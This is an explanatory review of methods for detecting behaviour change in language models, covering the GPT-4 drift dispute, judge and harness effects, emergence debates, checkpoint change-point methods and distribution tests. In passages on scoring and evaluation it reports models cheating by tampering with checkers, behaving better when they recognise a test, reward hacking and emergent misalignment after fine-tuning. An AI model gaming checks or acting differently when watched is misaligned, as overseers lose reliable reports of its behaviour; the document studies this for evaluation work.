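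More broadly, they distinguished capability from behaviour. Capabilities come from pretraining, which developers rarely repeat, while frequent fine-tuning affects which capabilities the model displays in response to a given prompt. They therefore expected behaviour to change often while capabilities stayed roughly constant, and saw nothing in the study to contradict this. They said the study offered no evidence that OpenAI had degraded GPT-4 to save money, but did not claim to know whether it had. The distinction is less clear for current models, since reinforcement learning after pretraining can add reasoning ability as well as change style.

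### The revised figures

The final edition, from October 2023, adds 500 composite numbers to the 500 primes. GPT-4's accuracy now falls from 84.0% to 51.1%, and GPT-3.5's rises from 49.6% to 76.2%. If the answers on the primes are the same as in the first edition, simple arithmetic gives the accuracy on the composites:

| Version | Primes | All 1,000 numbers | Composites (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
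| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 84.0% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 51.1% | 99.8% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 7.4% | 49.6% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 76.2% | 65.6% |

A fall of 33 points still looks like a serious loss, and it seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that the March version labelled nearly every number prime. The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Chen and colleagues drew theirs uniformly, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes with no factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. About 95% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, the range of the primes in the test, have a factor below 30, and about two-thirds end in an even digit or a 5.

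Calling every number with such an ending composite and every other number prime would therefore score about 84% on the balanced test, the same as GPT-4 in March. GPT-4 may not have used the last digit, but its score is no evidence of a deeper ability to test for primes. The June version, which answered "No" without any working, did not use even the last digit. Balancing the answers removed the first fault but left a subtler one, which is that most of the composites could be recognised by their last digit.

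The revision changed the coding result more. When Chen and colleagues removed the text around the programs, the share of GPT-4's solutions that passed rose from 52% in March to 70% in June, instead of falling from 52% to 10%. With only 50 problems, the standard error of that difference is nearly 10 points if the two sets of solutions are treated as independent, so there is modest evidence of improvement and none of a decline. For GPT-3.5, the corrected figures are 46% and 48%.

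The first figures outlived the correction. Fortune (2024) was still reporting a fall from about 97% to under 3% the following February.

### What survives of the 2023 findings

Several shifts do not depend on the choice of numbers or on the code judge. The clearest is that the June version of GPT-4 no longer wrote out its reasoning when asked to. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this on the prime questions, and a second mathematical task in the final edition, counting happy numbers, shows the effect on accuracy. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. Telling the March version to think step by step raised its accuracy from 27.0% to 83.6%, but the same instruction raised the June version's only from 32.0% to 35.2%. Without the instruction, the June version was slightly more accurate than the March version. A change in how the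 model responds to a prompt explains this better than a general loss of skill does.

GPT-4 also declined to answer more often. It gave a usable answer to 97.6% of 1,506 opinion-poll questions in March and 22.1% in June, when it typically replied that it had no personal opinions. Its direct answers to 100 sensitive questions fell from 21 to 5. With a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training), they fell from 78 to 31. GPT-3.5's direct answers without a jailbreak rose from 2 to 8, but a net difference of six questions is much weaker evidence of a change.

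GPT-3.5 kept answering nearly all the opinion questions, but 27% of its answers changed between versions. For these questions, Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, a control that the prime-number result lacks. The two runs disagreed on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so chance accounts for only a small part of the 27%.

Strict formatting rules affected other results in the final edition, sometimes in the newer version's favour. In one test, GPT-4 had to search Wikipedia through LangChain, a software framework that requires every reply to follow a set format. The March version scored 1.2% and the newer version 37.8%, apparently in part because the framework couldn't read the March version's replies. In one example, the March version failed even though it had found the right answer.

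Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. The most dramatic drop was in a test that required a yes or no answer inside square brackets. Success fell from 99.5% to 0.5% because the June version began the word in the brackets with a capital letter. That change could break a customer's software, but most readers would not say the model had almost entirely lost the ability to follow instructions. The results are more persuasive for sensitive questions on which GPT-4 was told to avoid the word "sorry" and the phrase "as an AI model". It obeyed on 74% of them in March and 19% in June.

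The study therefore found a behavioural discontinuity between two fixed versions, and a company whose product depended on the March version would have had good reason to complain. Narayanan and Kapoor note that such a company would take little comfort in knowing that the model could still do the work with rewritten prompts. However, the evidence did not support the claim that GPT-4 had lost ability. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) named three hard problems in evaluating language models, which were sensitivity to the prompt, construct validity (whether a test measures what its name suggests) and contamination.

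### The December claim

In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, cutting its answers short or declining tasks. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and said the change was not intentional. One popular theory was that the model had learned from human writing that people work less in December.

The developer Rob Lynch, whose post the programmer Simon Willison quotes, tested the theory on GPT-4 Turbo. He sent the same coding task 477 times with a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) giving the date as May, and 477 times with one giving it as December. The answers averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of about 5%, with a p-value of roughly 2 in 10 million.

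Another researcher, Ian Arawjo, tried to repeat the experiment and found no significant difference. TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* says that others had reproduced Lynch's result, but presents the matter as unsettled. How much a failed replication counts against the original result depends on its statistical power. Lynch's figures imply that answers to this one prompt varied with a standard deviation of about 630 characters, so a repeat with 80 answers for each month would miss a true difference as large as the one Lynch reported more than four times in ten. A repeat with 190 answers for each month would miss it about one time in ten.

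Even if the difference is real, it only weakly supports the theory. Lynch compared two dates on one task. Almost any edit to a prompt might change the average length a little, and only a comparison across all twelve months could show that December was unusual. The two conditions also used the same model, so the experiment found no change in the model. A 5% reduction in length could hardly explain why ChatGPT was refusing tasks.

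The experiment does point to a possible confound in comparisons over time. If a chat service inserts the current date into its system prompt, two tests a month apart use different prompts even when the auditor types the same words. An auditor with access to the system prompt can avoid this by using the same date in both tests.

### When the judge changes

In the 2023 dispute, the model changed while the scoring rules stayed the same. When a language model does the scoring, its provider may update that model too. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how far such an update can move scores when the material under test doesn't change.

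Sunkavalli used 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which examiners mark from 0 to 1,000. Twelve language models scored every essay three times. They included five pairs of older and newer models from the same provider, and four of these pairs were successive versions in one family. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data.

| Older and newer judge | Change in average score | Change in agreement with human marks (90% interval) |
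|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five changes in average score are significant at the 1% level. Sunkavalli set the threshold with a permutation test. If an update had no effect on severity, the difference between an essay's new and old scores would be as likely to be positive as negative. Sunkavalli therefore flipped the signs at random many times and each time recorded the largest average difference among the five pairs. Using the largest of the five keeps the false-positive rate at 1% for the whole set of comparisons.

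The last column of the table uses weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Sunkavalli had predicted "silent drift", in which a judge becomes harsher or more lenient while its agreement with human marks stays the same. To confirm this, a pair had to pass an equivalence test, which required the whole interval to lie within a preset margin of 0.02 in either direction, and none of the five pairs did.

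Failing an equivalence test does not prove that agreement changed. The Llama interval includes zero, so agreement may not have changed, and the Opus interval extends past the margin by only 0.001. In the other three pairs, the whole interval lies outside the margin, which is good evidence of a change. Agreement improved in two of these pairs and worsened in one, so updates do not reliably make a judge better or worse.

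A user who tracked only the correlation with human marks would have missed nearly all of this. The correlation measures how closely a judge's ranking of essays matches the human ranking, and it stays the same if the judge adds or subtracts the same number of points from every essay. All twelve judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points. From Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, the correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.53 while the average score fell by 133 points. A school that switched from one to the other between two year groups would have seen its pupils' writing appear to get much worse.

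The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and no outside party has verified when he fixed the protocol. All the models ran on Amazon Bedrock, so a change in the serving software could account for part of a shift that looks like a change of weights. The study used student essays, and the shifts may be larger or smaller when a judge scores another model's refusals or flattery. The design is still strong on the main point, because the essays were identical and the students therefore cannot be responsible for any of the differences.

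### Harnesses and scoring rules

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It presents each task, passes the model's actions back to the test and controls how much of the earlier history the model can see. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzle environments. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory of the task.

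Both scores are legitimate measurements of the same model. The foundation treats the first as the score to compare with other models, while the second is closer to what a customer can get by using everything OpenAI provides. Anyone who compared the 99.9% with an older model's score on the standard harness would attribute to the new version 37 points that came from the software around it.

The scoring rule can matter as much as the harness. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do without help, estimates models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR published three different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

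The same set of attempts can produce different horizons depending on how cheating is scored. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that each take a person four hours. It completes 45 honestly, passes 15 by cheating (for instance, by tampering with the automatic checker), and fails 40. The success rate is 45% if cheating counts as failure and 60% if it counts as success. If the evaluator discards the attempts that involved cheating, the rate is 45 out of 85, or 53%. The horizon is below four hours under the first rule and above four hours under the other two.

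The two rules also respond differently to a new version. If an update makes the model cheat on 15 tasks that it used to complete honestly, its score drops under the first rule but stays the same under the second, even though its behaviour has changed in a way that most users would want to know about. Evaluators can avoid choosing between the rules by publishing separate rates for honest success, cheating and failure. Reporting correctness and format separately would likewise have resolved the argument over GPT-4's code.

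### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. This confound is harder to remove than a change of judge or harness, because it arises inside the model. An auditor can keep the prompts, judge and harness the same and still get a different score because a newer version detects the test more often.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI published evidence of such a change in September 2025. During one OpenAI training run, the model's written reasoning showed suspicion of a test more often, with the rate rising from 2% to 20.6%. They also found causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, when they believe they are being evaluated.

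The effect on a score depends on two things, the recognition rate r and the gap between behaviour in recognised and unrecognised tests:

measured rate = r × (rate when the model recognises the test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the scenarios it takes to be real and in 2% of those it recognises as tests. If r, the share it recognises as tests, rises from 2% to 20.6%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 9.8% to 8.4%. The model seems to have become safer, even though its behaviour in situations it believes to be real has not changed.

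The formula also limits how much this confound can explain. Even if the model never misbehaved in a test it recognised, a rise in recognition from 2% to 20.6% would lower the measured rate by only about a fifth. A refusal or deception rate that halved over the same run would need another explanation as well. But this limit holds only if the model mentions every case of recognition in its written reasoning. It can probably recognise some tests without mentioning it, in which case r is higher than it seems and the possible effect is larger.

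Comparing only the responses that don't mention a test biases the comparison, because the remaining scenarios are the more realistic ones, or the ones in which the model reasoned less, and a newer version will leave a different selection from an older one. It is better to compare the versions separately on scenarios that both rarely recognise as tests and on scenarios that both often recognise. If the new version improves only on the scenarios that are often recognised, recognition is a likely cause. Making the test scenarios closer to ordinary use reduces the confound directly, though newer models may recognise scenarios that older ones did not.

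### Controls for a comparison of versions

The basic control for a change of judge is to have one judge score both versions' outputs. If the old judge is no longer available, the auditor can re-score the old outputs with the new judge, if someone saved them. Suppose an old version's answers averaged 600 points under the old judge and a new version's averaged 500 under the new judge. The auditor re-scores the saved answers with the new judge and gets an average of 467. The change of judge accounts for a fall of 133 points, and the new version scores 33 points higher than the old one under the new judge.

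Scoring the new answers with the old judge as well would show whether the improvement is the same size under both judges. This is possible only while both judges are available. The provider withdrew Sunkavalli's access to Sonnet 4 partway through his study, so he has no Sonnet 4 scores for the English essays he had also planned to use.

When re-scoring everything would cost too much, re-scoring a fixed set of anchor items can reveal a shift in the judge. Sunkavalli found that re-scoring 20 essays under both versions of a judge would detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, required about 100 essays. Correcting the scores with 100 human-marked anchors for each version reduced the false 133-point decline to almost nothing on average, and to within 13 points of zero in 95% of simulated cases.

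Such a correction assumes that the judge's bias is about the same for all items. On some of the English essay sets, the judges were harsher towards strong essays than towards weak ones, so a single correction would have been wrong at both ends of the scale. The anchors should therefore resemble the outputs the auditor wants to compare, and saved outputs from the old version are usually the best choice.

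The harness needs the same checks as the judge. An auditor who adopts a new harness for a new version should also run the old version in it, because a gain that appears for both comes from the harness. A fixed harness can still be unfair if its design suits one version better, as when LangChain could not parse GPT-4's replies from March. Reading a sample of the failures by hand is an easy way to find this kind of problem, and would also have revealed the marks around GPT-4's code.

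Test items should be balanced so that a model cannot do well by always giving the same answer, and should include enough hard cases that simple shortcuts fail. The results should show accuracy separately for each correct answer. An auditor can check all this before querying any model by calculating what a few trivial strategies would score. A program that always printed "yes" would have scored 100% on the original prime-number test and 50% on the revised one. A program that looked only at the last digit would have matched GPT-4 on the revised test.

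## Abrupt changes within a training run

A scoring rule can create a false drop between two versions, as the code judge did for GPT-4, and it can make gradual learning look sudden. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On such tasks, models typically score no better than chance up to a certain size and well above chance beyond it.

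These claims compare models of different sizes, but the argument over them also applies to checkpoints of one model, because a model's predictions improve gradually during training too.

### The metric objection

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that all-or-nothing scoring produces most of the apparent jumps. Suppose a task needs an answer of L tokens and the model gets each token right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p^L. For 20 tokens:

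| Accuracy per token | Whole answer correct | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 0.80 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

As the model's per-token accuracy rises from 80% to 99%, its exact-match score rises from almost zero to 82%. The number of wrong tokens falls in proportion to the per-token error rate, without a jump. These figures treat token errors as independent, which they are not in real answers, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that this approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves.

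Small test sets exaggerate the effect. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.70 gets about one answer in 1,250 completely right, so on 100 questions it will probably score zero and seem to lack the ability altogether.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models of several sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that would have to change to make an answer right, and the jumps seen with accuracy became smooth improvements. When they kept accuracy but added many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had labelled by hand appeared under just two scoring rules: exact match, and a rule that gives a point only if the model assigns the correct option the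 highest probability.

Part of their survey of BIG-Bench is less convincing. To flag possible emergence automatically, they divided the range of scores by the typical step between neighbouring model sizes:

emergence score = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of squared steps)

The sign is positive if the highest score belongs to a larger model than the lowest score does. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The squared steps are 25, 100 and 4,900. Their median is 100, which has a square root of 10, so the result is 85/10, or 8.5. This is below the threshold that Schaeffer and colleagues used, although most readers would call the last step a jump. With only four models, the measure does not separate a jump from steady progress well, since four evenly spaced scores would get 3.

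### Sudden changes that the objection does not explain

A jump in exact-match accuracy is therefore poor evidence of a jump in the model's underlying probabilities. The jump in accuracy can still matter in practice. Someone who uses a model to copy 20-token reference codes needs the whole code to be right, so the jump can make the model useful to them for the first time.

The objection also can't explain sudden changes in continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested intermediate checkpoints on two collections of multiple-choice exam questions, measuring accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three began to improve markedly once the pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting text, fell below a certain level. However,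 the curves bend rather than jump, and they are plotted against loss, so they don't show how quickly the change happened in training time.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports discontinuities in continuous internal measures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Some of the remaining jumps may come from training data that resembles the test.

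Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss falls smoothly. If it drops steeply partway through a run, the choice of accuracy measure can't be the cause.

### Finding the sharpest bend

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found such a drop in BERT, which learns by predicting hidden words in a sentence. (The first author is Angelica Chen, not the Lingjiao Chen of the ChatGPT study.) The drop came between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps in all three seeds. To date it and related changes, they looked for the checkpoint t at which a measure f speeds up most:

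break(f, Δ) = the t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

The first bracket is the gain over the next Δ steps, and the second is the gain over the previous Δ steps. Suppose accuracy at checkpoints 5,000 steps apart is 50, 51, 52, 66, 72 and 73%. At the third checkpoint, the next gain is 14 points and the previous one is 1, a difference of 13. At the fourth, the gains are 6 and 14, a difference of −8. The method therefore dates the break to the third checkpoint, where the sharp rise begins. For a quantity that falls, such as the loss, the analyst reverses the sign.

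The formula has no significance threshold, so it always returns a date, even for pure noise. If each accuracy score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference in gains has a standard deviation of √6, or about 2.4 points. Across 60 checkpoints, the largest difference would then typically be between 5 and 6 points even without a break.

Chen and colleagues' evidence for a real change comes from two measures of grammar. The first was internal and recorded how well the model's attention (the weights that determine which other words it draws on) picks out each word's grammatical partners. The second was the model's accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself", in which the model should assign the grammatical sentence a higher probability. In every seed, the internal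 measure spiked first and accuracy on BLiMP began to rise sharply soon after.

Both breaks remained when Chen and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones. For BLiMP, they divided the model's probability for the good sentence by the sum of its probabilities for both sentences in the pair. The breaks also remained when they replaced training steps on the horizontal axis with the distance the weights had travelled, in case the optimiser had started taking longer steps.

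Chen and colleagues then added a training penalty for attention between grammatically related words. With the penalty, neither break appeared clearly, and accuracy on BLiMP after 100,000 steps was 67%, compared with 74% without it. A penalty like this may harm the model in other ways, and the loss did get worse. They found stronger evidence by removing the penalty at different times, which shifted the internal change. The improvement on BLiMP still followed that change.

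Comparing finished models would have missed this connection, because the internal measure did not correlate significantly with BLiMP accuracy across the 25 MultiBERTs. The evidence for the connection comes from only three seeds of one small model, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the breaks might vanish with a better architecture or optimiser settings.

Behaviour can also change abruptly while the loss curve stays smooth. In the models with the penalty, the ability to use contexts of different lengths improved in separate bursts while the overall loss declined gradually.

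### Comparing outputs on either side of a checkpoint

The break score needs a measure chosen in advance. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, adapted a method from physics that compares everything a model might write in response to a prompt. For each candidate point between two checkpoints, the procedure is as follows:

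1. Take the L checkpoints before the point and average their probabilities for each possible output x. Call the result p(x).
2. Do the same for the L checkpoints after the point, to get q(x).
3. Calculate how far apart p and q are.
4. Repeat for every candidate point and look for peaks.

Nobody can list every possible text, so the software samples outputs from the checkpoints and calculates how probable each output is under the others. Arnold and colleagues consider three measures of distance:

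total variation = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

Jensen-Shannon divergence = ½ Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/m(x)] + ½ Σ q(x) ln[q(x)/m(x)], where m is the average of p and q

linear dissimilarity = ½ Σ [p(x) − q(x)]² / [p(x) + q(x)]

Suppose a model has only two possible outputs, and it refuses 10% of the time before the point and 30% after it. The total variation is 0.20, so someone shown a single response could correctly guess which side it came from at most 60% of the time. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.032 (maximum 0.69), and the linear dissimilarity is 0.063 (maximum 1). Arnold and colleagues mostly use linear dissimilarity because its estimates are less noisy.

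They checked the method on a change whose location they knew by giving models the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?" and varying T instead of the checkpoint. For an instruction-tuned Mistral model, the distance peaked at 42. But a peak need not reflect anything a user would care about. When the prompt was a bare number, all the Pythia models they tested showed a peak between 2020 and 2021, probably because the models' tokenizer splits numbers from 2021 upwards into two tokens instead of one.

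Arnold and colleagues studied public checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, at intervals of 1,000 training steps. With L = 1 and seven very short prompts, such as "I" and "?", the average distance peaked near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. Each peak came from a single unusual checkpoint, where the outputs changed drastically before returning almost to their earlier state at the next checkpoint. Arnold and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the checkpoints on either side. An auditor who used one of these unusual checkpoints as the "after" model would have found a large, statistically reliable shift that had almost disappeared 1,000 steps later.

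A larger L reduces this problem because one odd checkpoint makes up a small part of the average. With L = 6, the clear peaks were at the start of training and around step 80,000, when the weights in one layer were also changing quickly. But the timing of a change is less precise, because each side of the comparison now covers several thousand steps.

Some peaks also came at different times for different prompts. A model's behaviour therefore may not change at a single point, and averaging over many prompts can make several sharp changes look like one gradual change. The method could monitor thousands of prompts without a separate score for each. But it needs the model's probability for each token, which many commercial providers don't supply in full. It also shows only that outputs changed, not whether they became more or less harmful.

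### Dating changes in grammar

Change-point searches like those used on economic data can also be run on checkpoints. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a small model with Meta's OPT design on 100 million words and tracked it on the 67 categories of BLiMP. They measured the gap in perplexity between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Perplexity is higher for text to which the model assigns lower probability. The gap is a continuous measure, so the metric objection doesn't apply.

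In 24 of the 67 categories, the model preferred the ungrammatical sentences both early and late in training. Manna and colleagues suggest that it first learns which pairs of words often occur together and gets stuck when those pairs point the wrong way. To date the changes, they used a form of CUSUM and also ruptures, a software library for change-point search:

| Model's preference | Categories | Average date, CUSUM | Average date, ruptures |
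|---|---|---|---|
| Correct early and late | 34 | step 7,351 | step 6,234 |
| Wrong early, correct late | 9 | step 20,367 | step 6,994 |
| Wrong early and late | 24 | step 5,542 | step 6,798 |

The two methods often place the change at different steps. For one type of question, CUSUM places it at step 350 and ruptures places it at step 9,750. Both sets of results probably reflect the methods as much as the model.

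The CUSUM here picks the split with the largest difference between the average gap before it and the average gap after it, unlike Page's version, which keeps a running total. If the series rises in a straight line, that difference is the same at every split, so slight curvature or noise determines the date. If the series rises quickly and then levels off, the difference is largest near the beginning. This may be why 15 of the 24 persistently wrong categories are dated to step 350 or 1,250, among the first checkpoints of a 30,800-step run. Standard versions of the statistic give less weight to splits near the ends.

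The break dates from the ruptures library all fall on five checkpoints, between 3,450 and 9,750. By default, the library considers only every fifth observation as a possible break, which could explain the pattern.

Manna and colleagues chose CUSUM as their main method because it separated the three groups more clearly, and they report that the difference in dates is significant (p = 0.0006). The test is weaker than it looks because they defined the groups by whether the gap had the right sign early and late, so a later date for the "wrong early, correct late" group is partly built in.

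Manna and colleagues conclude that much of the model's grammar settles between steps 5,000 and 7,000. The weights in different layers also began to diverge at about that time, which gives the claim some independent support. But the study used one seed, and its listed settings raise the learning rate over 32,000 steps, longer than the whole run. If the rise was linear, the learning rate at step 6,000 was less than a fifth of its planned peak. Timing measured in steps is hard to interpret when later steps are larger, and the study did not repeat Chen's check with distance travelled.

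### Emergent misalignment during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change behaviour far outside that task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, did not appear in matched control models.

Turner and colleagues (2025) then reported that the change can be sharp. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, the product of two narrow matrices. At rank 1, these matrices are a single column and a single row, so training can adjust only one direction in each layer it modifies. According to the summary in *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), this direction was enough to produce the misalignment, and the model changed abruptly from aligned to misaligned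 behaviour.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model's scores on misalignment tests rose during reinforcement learning when it learned to collect reward without doing the intended task. Two changes that coincide within one training stage are stronger evidence of a link than two that coincide at a stage boundary, where the data and objective also change. But the timing alone can't rule out that something else the model learned then caused both.

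In July 2026, Rao and colleagues tested how robust the sharp transition is. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice about the same 6,000 questions, then on risky advice again. They also ran the sequence in the opposite order, and used both a rank-1 adapter and larger rank-32 adapters. They then asked eight harmless questions 50 times each and had a language model rate the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

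The misalignment itself was reproducible, and its rate rose steeply soon after training on risky advice began. The cut-off rating of 30 could explain some of that steepness. If the typical rating fell steadily from 40 to 20, the share of misaligned answers would rise from low to high over a short stretch of training. The average rating at each checkpoint would show whether this happened.

#### The search for an internal transition

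Rao and colleagues used Turner's method to look for a sudden turn in the path of the adapter's weights. At each step t, they drew one arrow from the current weights v(t) back to v(t − 5) and another forward to v(t + 5), and calculated the cosine of the angle between them. If the weights move in a straight line, the arrows point in opposite directions and the cosine is −1. A right-angle turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives +1.

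Rao and colleagues found a spike in the measure at step 200 of the first phase, but it did not line up with the rise in misaligned answers, and nothing similar appeared when they misaligned the model again. In the later phases, the measure had many peaks and troughs, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. They conclude that the measure is not a reliable sign of misalignment.

This is good evidence against treating a turn in the weights as a general warning sign, but weaker evidence that Turner's original transition was not real. Rao and colleagues studied one model and report no repeat runs with other seeds. Their spike comes from the rank-1 adapter, while the behavioural curve they compare it with appears to come from the rank-32 setup. That curve is also based on only eight questions, which limits what it can show about how broad the misalignment was.

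#### Realignment and response length

In their first results on recovery, Rao and colleagues realigned the misaligned model almost at once with forty examples of safe advice. It then stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. It looked as though a little good data could both realign a model and protect it from becoming misaligned again.

Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers in their training data were much longer than the risky ones, so the switch from risky to safe data was confounded by a change in length. When they matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the model could again become misaligned after it had recovered.

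The experiment does not show why length mattered. Forty long answers contain more tokens than forty short ones, so they provide more training. They may also have taught the model a longer, more careful style that the judge rated as safer. Either way, a developer testing whether safe data repairs a model should match the two datasets on length and format before attributing any difference to their content.

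### How checkpoint spacing limits claims of suddenness

No detector can show that a change was faster than the interval between checkpoints. Suppose a behaviour changes along an S-shaped curve and takes 1,000 steps to get from 10% to 90% of the way. The largest share of the change that can fall between two neighbouring checkpoints depends on their spacing:

| Steps between checkpoints | Largest share of the change in one interval |
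|---|---|
| 100 | 11% |
| 500 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 80% |
| 5,000 | more than 99% |

A curve that is visibly gradual with checkpoints every 100 steps can look like an instant switch with checkpoints every 5,000. An analyst who calls a change sudden should therefore state the checkpoint spacing and say "within 5,000 steps", not "at step 20,000".

Chen and colleagues ran into this limit when they looked for the same breaks in the MultiBERTs, whose first checkpoints are 20,000 steps apart. The internal measure had already spiked and levelled off by the first checkpoint, so the results fit the pattern from their own runs but can't show when the spike came or how long it took. Even in their own runs, they could not tell whether the abilities to use contexts of different lengths emerged together or one after another, because the checkpoints may have been further apart than the changes.

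An analyst can judge whether two changes coincided only as precisely as the less frequently measured series allows. Rao and colleagues saved the adapter's weights every five steps but state that they measured behaviour at every 25th checkpoint, which would be every 125 steps, although they also report a behavioural result from step 5. At that spacing, a turn in the weights at step 200 could fall 75 steps after one behavioural measurement and 50 steps before the next. An analyst could then rule out a large mismatch in timing but could not confirm a close match.

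Denser checkpoints help only if each measurement is precise enough. If the refusal rate rises by 7 points over ten intervals, the average step is 0.7 points, and a test with a standard error of 2 points can't distinguish a steady climb from a jump in the middle.

If the training software can reproduce a run exactly, a developer can save few checkpoints at first and fill in the gaps later. The developer restarts from the last checkpoint before the change, with the same data order and random choices, and saves every few steps through the interval where the change occurred. Restarting with a different data order would instead show whether the change still comes at the same point.

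## Tests that compare one version with another

An outside auditor rarely has a developer's checkpoints, and usually has only two versions of a model and the answers each one gives. The traditional method is to compare the two versions' average scores. Paired tests such as McNemar's are still suitable for that, and *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes a one-sided form to detect losses of accuracy. But behaviour can change while the average stays the same, so since 2024 researchers have developed tests that compare whole distributions of answers or scores.

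*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) shows that a model and its compressed copy can have similar accuracy but get different questions right. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between a model and a compressed copy of it, each on one benchmark task. The share of questions that only one of the two models got right was typically about five times the net difference in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the accuracies were identical, but in 128 of these the two models got different questions right.

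Graded scores have the same problem. Richter and colleagues illustrate it with a normal and a Poisson distribution that both have a mean and standard deviation of 1. If scores below zero are unsafe, only the normal distribution produces unsafe scores.

### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares models' answers directly, without scoring them for any behaviour. Many companies serve the same open models, and a provider may quantise a model (store its weights less precisely to save money), watermark its output or fine-tune it without telling customers. The auditor collects answers from a trusted copy of the model and from the provider's endpoint, the network address where customers reach the model, then tests the null hypothesis that both produce the same distribution of answers to the chosen prompts. The same test can compare one endpoint's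 answers in March with its answers in June.

The test measures distance by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a kernel, a function k that gives the similarity of two answers to the same prompt. In the form that Gao and colleagues use,

MMD = (average k within P) + (average k within Q) − 2 × (average k between P and Q)

where P and Q are the two sources. If they have the same distribution, answers from different sources are as similar on average as answers from the same source, and the MMD is zero.

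The simplest kernel is 1 if two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. *AgentProv* (2026) uses such a kernel to compare the tools that AI agents choose. Suppose an old version chooses a search engine 50% of the time, a calculator 30% and no tool 20%, while a new version chooses them 40%, 40% and 20% of the time. Two choices by the old version match 38% of the time, two choices by the new version match 36% of the time, and one choice from each version also match 36% of the time. The distance is 0.38 + 0.36 − 2 × 0.36 = 0.02.

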